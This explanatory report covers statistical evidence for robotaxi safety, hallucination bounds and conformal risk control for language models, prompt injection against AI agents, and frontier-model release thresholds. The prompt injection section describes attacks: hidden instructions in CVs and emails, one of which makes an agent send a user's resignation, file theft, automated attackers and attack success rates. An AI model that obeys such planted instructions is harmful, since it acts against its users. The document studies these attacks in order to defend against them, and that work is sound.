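One advantage of shared software is that a successful repair can reach every car within days. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can also take them all off the freeway at once. Withdrawing the cars worked well, but relying on a repair and sending them back worked badly. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why the company did not treat its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it reports them to NHTSA at all. An early report would at least let an outsider question a fix before the fault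 returns.

### Why new software weakens old evidence

Each update also makes the accumulated mileage less informative. In a calculation by Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who started out 90% confident to make the claim. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version still needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version and supports the new one only as far as the assessor trusts the comparison between them.

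At 5 million miles a week, 19 million miles would take about four weeks and 170 million about eight months. A company that releases software every few weeks might never drive that far on one version. The same calculation applies when a company moves into a new city. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter, but its published crash comparison covers only five.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Both points are fair, and a steadily low crash rate across many releases is some evidence that the company's development process works. But the combined rate describes the fleet's past and doesn't set a strict limit on the latest version's risk. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old evidence could remain useful if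 the car relied on a simple safety system that stayed the same while the rest of the software changed. That would help only with dangers the simple system can detect, and it may not be triggered if the car fails to recognise that a lane is closed.

### What insurance claims add

Waymo's crash figures include every crash, whoever caused it. Liability claims come closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. Insurers also need claims data to set prices. Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, has worked with Waymo on two studies that compare Waymo's claims per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo summarises the results.

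| Claims against Waymo, compared with human drivers | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 3.8 million miles | 76% fewer | None |
| Second study, 25 million miles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Second study, compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The comparison with newer cars is the most informative because it removes some of the advantage Waymo gets from modern vehicles. It barely changes the results. The first study found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles.

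The studies are not fully independent of Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also wrote papers on the company's crash rates. Swiss Re has good reason to want accurate numbers, since an insurer that underestimates claims loses money, but it might also want business from a growing industry.

If the average injury claim cost the same, 90% fewer claims would reduce the expected cost of injury claims by 90%. A careful insurer would cut the premium by less than that, because it would also have to hold capital in case one fault caused hundreds of crashes before Waymo could stop the cars. A claims record without such an event is little help in deciding how much capital to hold.

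Claims also appear only after someone suffers a loss. If a car illegally passes a school bus and no child is in the way, nobody makes a claim. An insurer could still raise its price after reading about the violations, but it would find no reason to in the claims record. The pressure on Waymo came from regulators who could order a recall or take away freeway access.

### Waymo's safety case and outside checks

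Waymo decides whether new software is ready using a safety framework and a safety case, whose main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers divide up the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and test each proposed release against those criteria. Waymo uses its crash record only afterward, to check whether the process worked.

The data support Waymo's process for judging its cars ready on ordinary streets, but the process failed on freeways. Waymo judged the cars ready to return to freeways in June, and by October they were entering closed lanes again. Either the acceptance criteria for construction zones were too weak or the tests did not resemble real closures closely enough, and an outsider would need to see both the criteria and the tests to tell which.

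Academic journals have reviewed Waymo's methods for analysing crashes. An independent auditor found that its remote assistance, in which a person gives a car information about an ambiguous situation, follows good industry practice. Neither check would show whether a new software release can recognise a closed lane. Federal law requires the FAA to approve an aircraft before it flies, but does not require NHTSA to approve a driving system before it goes on the road.

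As a result, outsiders often discover faults by watching the cars. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school-bus violations, and a passenger filmed a Waymo car driving through cones with police in pursuit. Waymo's own safety committee also reviewed the freeway incidents and restricted driving before any regulator ordered it to, but the company decided for itself when the cars were ready to return.

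California's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Before the cars return, testers could measure how often the cars enter closed lanes, though not their death rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 varied closures without an error, in realistic simulations, on test tracks or on freeways with a human ready to take over. If the DMV set the number and chose some of the closures itself, Waymo could not pass by training its software on the test.

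## Wrong answers from language models: statistical limits on the error rate

Unlike fatal robotaxi crashes, wrong answers from language models are common enough to measure. A model can also decline to answer, a safe option that a car in moving traffic often lacks. Limiting a model's error rate therefore depends largely on deciding when it should answer.

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

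### Why some error remains

Developers first train a model, called a "base model", to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if every sentence in that text is true.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. A model that generates only valid statements would have to tell the two kinds apart, so a poor classifier must also be an error-prone generator:

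error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The middle term is usually tiny. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's output scores above the cut-off and how often the training text does. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

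Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones missing from its training text. The number of facts that appear exactly once indicates how many are missing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of new species. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction from this figure, which shrinks as the training set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

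The theorem sets a minimum error rate for base models, but it doesn't apply in the same way to finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise output "I don't know". The bound doesn't rule this out because the system abstains far more often than the text it learned from, which makes its δ large. Developers train base models further before release and could teach them to abstain too.

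The theory also depends on what counts as an error. An earlier version by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as anything that could appear in the source documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one (*Innovation*, 2026). The 2025 proof allows any definition of error but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so real error rates may be higher.

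### Why models still guess

Kalai and colleagues blame language models' wrong answers on the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Most of these benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

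p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with a penalty of one point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. Models answer difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without search tools. The instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident, and another model grades the answers. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

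wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Every question has an answer, and the rate's denominator is the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The rate therefore measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained, not how often its answers are wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although it scored higher overall than GPT-6 Astra.

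The leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score (right answers minus wrong ones). We can use these figures to calculate what four of the models do with 100 questions, after rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or withheld | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
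| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on the benchmark but also one of the higher hallucination rates. It gets so many questions right that few are left to abstain on. Gemini 4 Argon makes far fewer errors but gives far fewer right answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, Fable scores 67 and Argon 46. If it loses nine times as many, Argon scores 30 and Fable −29. The two tie when the penalty is about three times the points for a right answer. This comparison is rough, because a model might abstain more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

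These rates also overstate the errors in everyday use, since Artificial Analysis selects questions that are hard for leading models. Its overall ranking of models now gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers who want a high rank therefore have some reason to train their models to abstain rather than guess.

### Choosing when to answer

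A company that deploys a model can also enforce abstention by blocking any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for choosing that threshold. The procedure works with any model, even if the confidence scores are inaccurate.

1. Choose a loss. Here it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention.
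2. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions users will ask. Record the model's answer and confidence score for each.
3. Raise the threshold until the adjusted average loss is no higher than the target, α:

(n/(n + 1)) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 in this case. With 1,000 calibration questions, a 5% target and k wrong answers, the condition becomes

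(k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.05

so k can be at most 49. The extra 1 treats the next user's question as though the model will get it wrong. The guarantee holds if the calibration questions and the new one are "exchangeable", meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new question could then be any of the 1,001 with equal probability, so its expected loss is no more than the adjusted average.

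An invented model might produce these results:

| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Adjusted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20.1% |
| 0.6 | 820 | 104 | 10.5% |
| 0.8 | 640 | 49 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 18 | 1.9% |

The company would choose a threshold of 0.8, which blocks 151 wrong answers but also 209 right ones. A model that refused every question would meet the target too, so the error limit means little unless the company also reports how many questions go unanswered.

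Users of this model would still receive 49 wrong answers out of 640, or 7.7%, because the 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the model declines. The company cannot apply the formula directly to the share of given answers that are wrong. The original guarantee requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, and this share may do so. For example, if 2 of 40 answers are wrong and a higher threshold blocks one of the right ones, the share rises from 5% to 5.1%.

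Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a guarantee for this case. The company picks the lowest threshold at which the wrong share meets the target, and the limit includes an allowance for how unstable that choice is. For targets below 50%, the limit on the wrong share is

α + 2 × (1 − α) × K/(n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the ranking of confidence scores when one example is removed, averaged over possible samples. If K is 5, the allowance is about 1 percentage point, so a 5% target gives a guarantee of about 6%. K stays small if right answers mostly have higher scores than wrong ones, but the company has to estimate K from its data.

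### Shortening an answer instead of withholding it

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and withholding the whole answer because one claim is doubtful would waste the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims and remove those with low confidence scores. For example, the method might remove an exact date of birth from a biography but keep the person's profession. In tests on factual questions and mathematics, they could guarantee that 80–90% of answers were correct while keeping most of the original text.

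That still allows one answer in five or ten to contain a false claim, and removing claims can break an argument. If the filter deletes the second step of a calculation, the third may have nothing to support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. A doubtful early step can then lead to the removal of everything that depends on it.

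As with the rule of three, a lower limit requires more data. Even if the model makes no mistakes on the n calibration questions, the formula cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 labelled examples.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 5% limit applies to the average error rate over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 1,000 questions, nearly half of those samples would lead to a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%, though rarely above 6.5%. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments, on finding growths in medical images, the target was 10% and the average result over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A company that wants to be 95% confident that its own threshold meets a 5% limit should allow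 38 wrong answers in the calibration set, not 49.

The limit also applies to the average error rate across all questions. Suppose the model gets 18 of 900 routine calibration questions wrong, and 31 of the other 100, which concern drug doses. The total is 49, so the model passes despite a 31% error rate on the questions that matter most. The company could calibrate drug questions separately, but with only 100 examples the formula allows just 4 wrong answers.

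Errors in the labels also weaken the limit. If the grader marks one in five wrong answers as right, 49 recorded errors correspond to about 61 real ones, and the true rate is above 6%. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct.

Exchangeability fails when users start asking different questions. If the share of drug questions doubles from 10% to 20%, the old threshold no longer meets the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues' repair is to reweight the calibration data to match the new mix. Each drug question now counts twice and each routine question counts 0.89 times:

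31 × 2 + 18 × 0.89 ≈ 78 wrong answers per 1,000

The adjusted loss is about 8%, so the company must raise the threshold. This correction works only if the company knows the new mix of questions and the model is as accurate as before on each kind.

For other shifts, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general bound that adds up a distance between each calibration example and the new question. With 1,000 examples, a distance of 0.001 for each pushes the bound past 100%, making it useless. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound if all the calibration questions come independently from one source. The company fixes the threshold before the new question arrives, so if no set of possible questions and answers has risen in probability by more than 10 percentage points since calibration, the chance of an error can rise by at most 10 points, from 5% to 15%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*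 (2023) offers another extension for non-exchangeable data. But a company seldom knows in advance how far its users' questions will shift.

The method can also account for an attacker by counting a calibration answer as wrong if any input change in a specified set would make it wrong. This works better for small alterations to an image than for a chatbot, because an attacker can send a chatbot any text.

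### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Calibration cannot measure the rate of a failure that never occurs in the sample, such as dangerous instructions that a model produces once in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes forecasting such failures from the riskiest test queries. Each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, testers can estimate this probability without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output.

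Suppose testers measure 1,000 queries and find the pattern in the first three rows of this invented table. The forecast assumes the pattern continues.

| Chance that a query produces the harmful output | Share of queries with at least that chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 (forecast) | 1 in 100,000 |
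| 1 in 10 (forecast) | 1 in 1 million |

If the testers ran each of the 1,000 queries once, they would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the harmful output. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 3,000 per million queries. The forecast, which adds up the chances across the whole pattern, gives a much more specific rate of about 1.6 failures per million.

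Extrapolating in this way has some precedent. Wu and Hilton had earlier forecast the probability that a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) on artificial prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extends the idea to broader kinds of behaviour. It also cites evidence that the share of test prompts that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts.

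A forecast of frequent failures gives developers reason to repair the worst queries before release. A forecast of rare failures is weaker evidence, because it assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that no separate fault lies outside the measured range. Suppose a phrase always produces the harmful output and appears in 1 of every 100,000 queries. It would cause ten failures per million queries, about six times the forecast total, and a test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of missing it.

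## Prompt injection: limiting the damage when an AI agent is deceived

A fault triggered by one rare phrase may never appear in a test, but an attacker can search for it. AI agents read text written by strangers, which gives attackers many opportunities. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the user.

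*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter asks a model to score job applicants' CVs against the requirements. One applicant adds a line that the recruiter can't see, telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model processes this line along with the rest of the CV and may approve the applicant.

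The harm is small because the model can only recommend an interview. An agent that can also send email, spend money or open private files could do much more harm. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files through hidden instructions, VentureBeat reported.

### Why SQL injection had a fix and prompt injection does not

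Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types SQL into a form, such as a search box. If the website pastes that text straight into its own command, the database may run it, letting the visitor read or change the whole database.

Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database always treats the text as data and never as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of data leaks and better default settings.

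A language model receives the developer's instructions and text from strangers as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give priority to instructions from the right source, mark the untrusted text, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C explains that these measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the technology does not make. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He therefore tells organisations that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" and that no product can fully remove it.

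OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the agent in its Atlas web browser, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expects to keep finding and repairing weaknesses for years.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed in a given test. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

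1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Srivastava gives the same figure. If attempts aren't independent, a 1% chance per attempt can mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. If one agent in a hundred always falls for a trick and the others never do, repeating the trick a hundred times on the same agent leaves the attacker's chance at 1%. If the attacker instead has a hundred different tricks, and exactly one of them works on any given agent, trying them all always succeeds.

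Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be much better than their first. OpenAI built an automated attacker that drafts an attack, runs it on a simulated copy of the agent, studies the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. One of its attacks planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

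The number of victims is just as hard to predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. Many of the agents reading those inboxes run the same model, which makes a common-cause failure possible. The email might fool nearly all of them or none, whereas about ten would obey it if each of the thousand had an independent 1% chance of doing so.

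### Rates in the 2026 system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. The card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which ran 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
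|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with filters for dangerous requests switched on. When a filter intervened, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. This happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs, so its score partly reflects Opus 4.8, although the two models had almost the same success rate.

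These attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It therefore also reports a harder test on coding tasks. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The results below are for models that reason before they answer.

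| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse here, so neither test alone can rank the models. The independence formula also fails badly on these results. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would break about 39 of the 40. The attacker broke only 18, because its successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios. For the same model, the probes reduced successful attempts by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%, and the second figure matters more against a persistent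 attacker.

Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers do not know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, anyone can pay to use the same public model and practise on it unnoticed before attacking the target.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that the model is weaker against malicious text that users paste in themselves. An employee who copies a supplier's email into a chat could therefore be more exposed than before.

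OpenAI's figures come from different attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers an update of 3 August 2026, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the user attacked it directly. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol.

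Sol's 3.77% is not comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1% or 9.26%, because the attacks, tasks and safeguards all differ. The probability of a real breach also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can do, so none of these figures measures it.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A company has little control over how often attackers try, but it can decide what the agent is able to do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the agent has. Under that assumption, the most important safeguards are ordinary programs outside the model that restrict its actions. For example, a payment system can enforce a fixed limit even if a hidden instruction leads the model to request a larger payment.

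Suppose a small online shop's AI agent normally pays out £2,000 of refunds a day. The payment system rejects any refund above £100 and stops all refunds after £3,000 in a day. Staff check the total every morning. A sudden attack could take one day's allowance before midnight and another before staff arrive, so it would cost the shop at most £6,000, however often the attackers' attempts succeed.

The bound depends on staff noticing the theft. An attacker who took £200 a day might stay within the normal variation and collect £73,000 in a year. The limit also lets an attacker delay honest customers' refunds by using up the allowance.

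When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a customer's message could then look up that customer's orders but nobody else's.

Another limit depends on how easily the company can undo an action. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that are irreversible. For the shop, drafting a reply is in the lowest class, and sending one customer's address to another is in the highest. The company chooses a class, and a person must approve every action in that class or a higher one. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent gets no powers the first one lacked.

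Approval is a weak safeguard if people click "yes" out of habit. Srivastava would give a company credit for it only after testers slip known errors into a reviewer's normal workload and measure how many the reviewer catches. The testers should also measure how many correct actions the reviewer blocks, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

Logs can also help. An attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of rejected tool calls may be an early warning, as David C notes.

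### Separating instructions from data

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, try to recreate the protection of a parameterised query for agents. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work into three parts:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to carry it out.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
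3. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy.

For example, suppose a user asks the agent to add the meeting mentioned in an accountant's latest email to a calendar. The program has steps for finding the email, extracting a date and creating a calendar entry. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward tax documents, the agent won't forward them, even if the model reading the email is completely fooled, because the program has no step that forwards anything.

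The guarantee covers the program's steps and the data flows that the policy controls, but not whether the data is true, so the email could still contain a false date. CaMeL would not protect the recruiter either, because the model that scores the CV has to read it.

CaMeL also reduces what an agent can do. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes managing email and booking travel, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Someone must write the security policies, and a policy that requires the user to approve too many actions brings back the problem of users approving requests out of habit.

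Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later described several simpler designs. In one, the agent can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so hidden text in those results can't affect it. They thought general-purpose agents built on current language models were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommended building agents for specific tasks.

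### What the limits cost in usefulness

People want agents largely because agents can handle tasks that nobody planned in detail. OpenAI acknowledges that a browser agent's generality makes it useful but also exposes it to more attacks and lets those attacks do more damage. An agent can't handle much of an inbox if it can't act on email from strangers, and it saves its user little time if it asks permission at every step.

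One reply is that the limits can vary with the task. An agent comparing prices on public websites doesn't need access to the user's bank, and OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require them. It also recommends narrow instructions over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points suggests that agents can still complete many well-defined tasks under strict controls.

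This reply is convincing for tasks whose steps the user can specify in advance, but much weaker when the user wants the agent to read a message and decide what to do, because the untrusted text is then supposed to influence the action. For those tasks, the owner can require approval or cap the loss at an amount it can afford. If neither is enough, David C suggests that the task may not be suitable for a language model. That excludes some valuable uses, but a company that ignores the limits to keep those uses is relying on attackers to make little effort.

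### A refund agent with an untested limit

Srivastava uses a hypothetical refund agent to show how a company could rely on a limit without making sure it works. The agent answers customers' questions and can start refunds. A check on the company's server is supposed to reject any refund above a set amount.

Suppose a malicious note in a document makes the agent request a refund above the limit, but the agent still sends the customer a sensible reply. A test that grades only the replies would count this as a success. The agent could therefore score 100% even if nobody had checked whether the server blocks such refunds.

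Srivastava therefore tests the requests and the server's check separately. Before testing the check, the company decides that the 95% upper bound on the share of over-limit refunds that get through must be no more than 10%.

| Claim | Initial result | Result after adding an independent authorisation service |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden note cannot override the refund policy | False: 3 of 20 notes produced an over-limit request | Attacks still produce requests |
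| The server rejects over-limit refunds | Unresolved: 0 of 25 got through, upper bound 13.7% | Supported: 0 of 60 got through, upper bound 6.0% |
| The agent never completes an unauthorised refund | Unresolved: no evidence from realistic use | Still unresolved |

The initial test of the server had no failures, but it included too few attempts. These bounds come from a two-sided interval, which is stricter than the rule of three, so the company needed 36 attempts without a failure. After the retest by someone outside the development team, the company may run a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days, with human approval still in place, but it may not deploy the agent fully because the last claim remains unresolved.

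An upper bound of 6% is still high for a control that protects money. But a server check is conventional code, which doesn't fail at random as a model might. Reading the code and proving that every payment must pass through the check could be stronger evidence than another thousand attempts. Srivastava also accepts such verification.

The agent and all its test results are invented, and the method has not been tested in practice. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to examine, including whether independent testers find weaknesses that a company's own team misses and whether companies can keep the records at an acceptable cost.

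### When the evidence expires

The company also has to know when its test results stop being valid. Each test record has a review date and lists the components it depends on. Srivastava's rule of discarding evidence after a major change to a critical component is the strictest of several, and smaller changes or weaker dependencies affect the evidence less.

| Evidence depends on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
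|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still applies. Under "retest", the company may keep operating on the old evidence until a deadline, but may not give the agent more authority. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. Permission to operate expires no later than the evidence supporting it.

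For the refund agent, a major change to the model invalidates the test of over-limit refunds, and the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. Although the server is supposed to reject such refunds whatever the model does, a new model may use the tools in ways the old test did not cover, such as splitting one large refund into several small ones.

The table treats every patch separately, so twenty small patches could change an agent considerably without triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves companies to set their own limit on accumulated changes. The table also doesn't cover changes outside the system. If someone invents a new kind of attack, the record still looks valid because the model, prompt and server haven't changed. The company may not test against that attack until the review date or until money goes missing.

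## Releasing a frontier AI model: risk thresholds and safety cases

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has its best chance to limit harm from misuse before release. A shop can cap what its refund agent pays out, but the developer has no similar cap on this harm, because a user can take the model's advice and act on it anywhere.

In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to release a new model that it judged could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level of ability it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block certain requests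 in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can use, has looser safeguards.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

CB-1 and CB-2 are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold caps the probability of harm of a given size. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. Two models with the same capabilities can pose very different risks if one has good safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other.

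Risk thresholds limit the risk itself, which is what people care about. A company that sets one in advance finds it harder to justify to itself accepting a higher risk later, and it can drop a safeguard that turns out not to reduce the risk. But someone has to estimate the risk, which is far harder than testing a capability, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

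Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. US nuclear regulators similarly turned their goals for limiting public deaths into a simpler guideline on core damage.

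In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues also call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case, such as what people could do without it, and setting thresholds with a margin of safety. They would extend thresholds beyond weapons and cyberattacks to harms such as large-scale discrimination. Those harms build up across many decisions, so testing whether a model can do one dangerous thing would miss them.

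### How the EU and Anthropic define acceptable risk

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers for each major risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer then adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. As under Article 9 of the AI Act, the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and has to justify it.

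The Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

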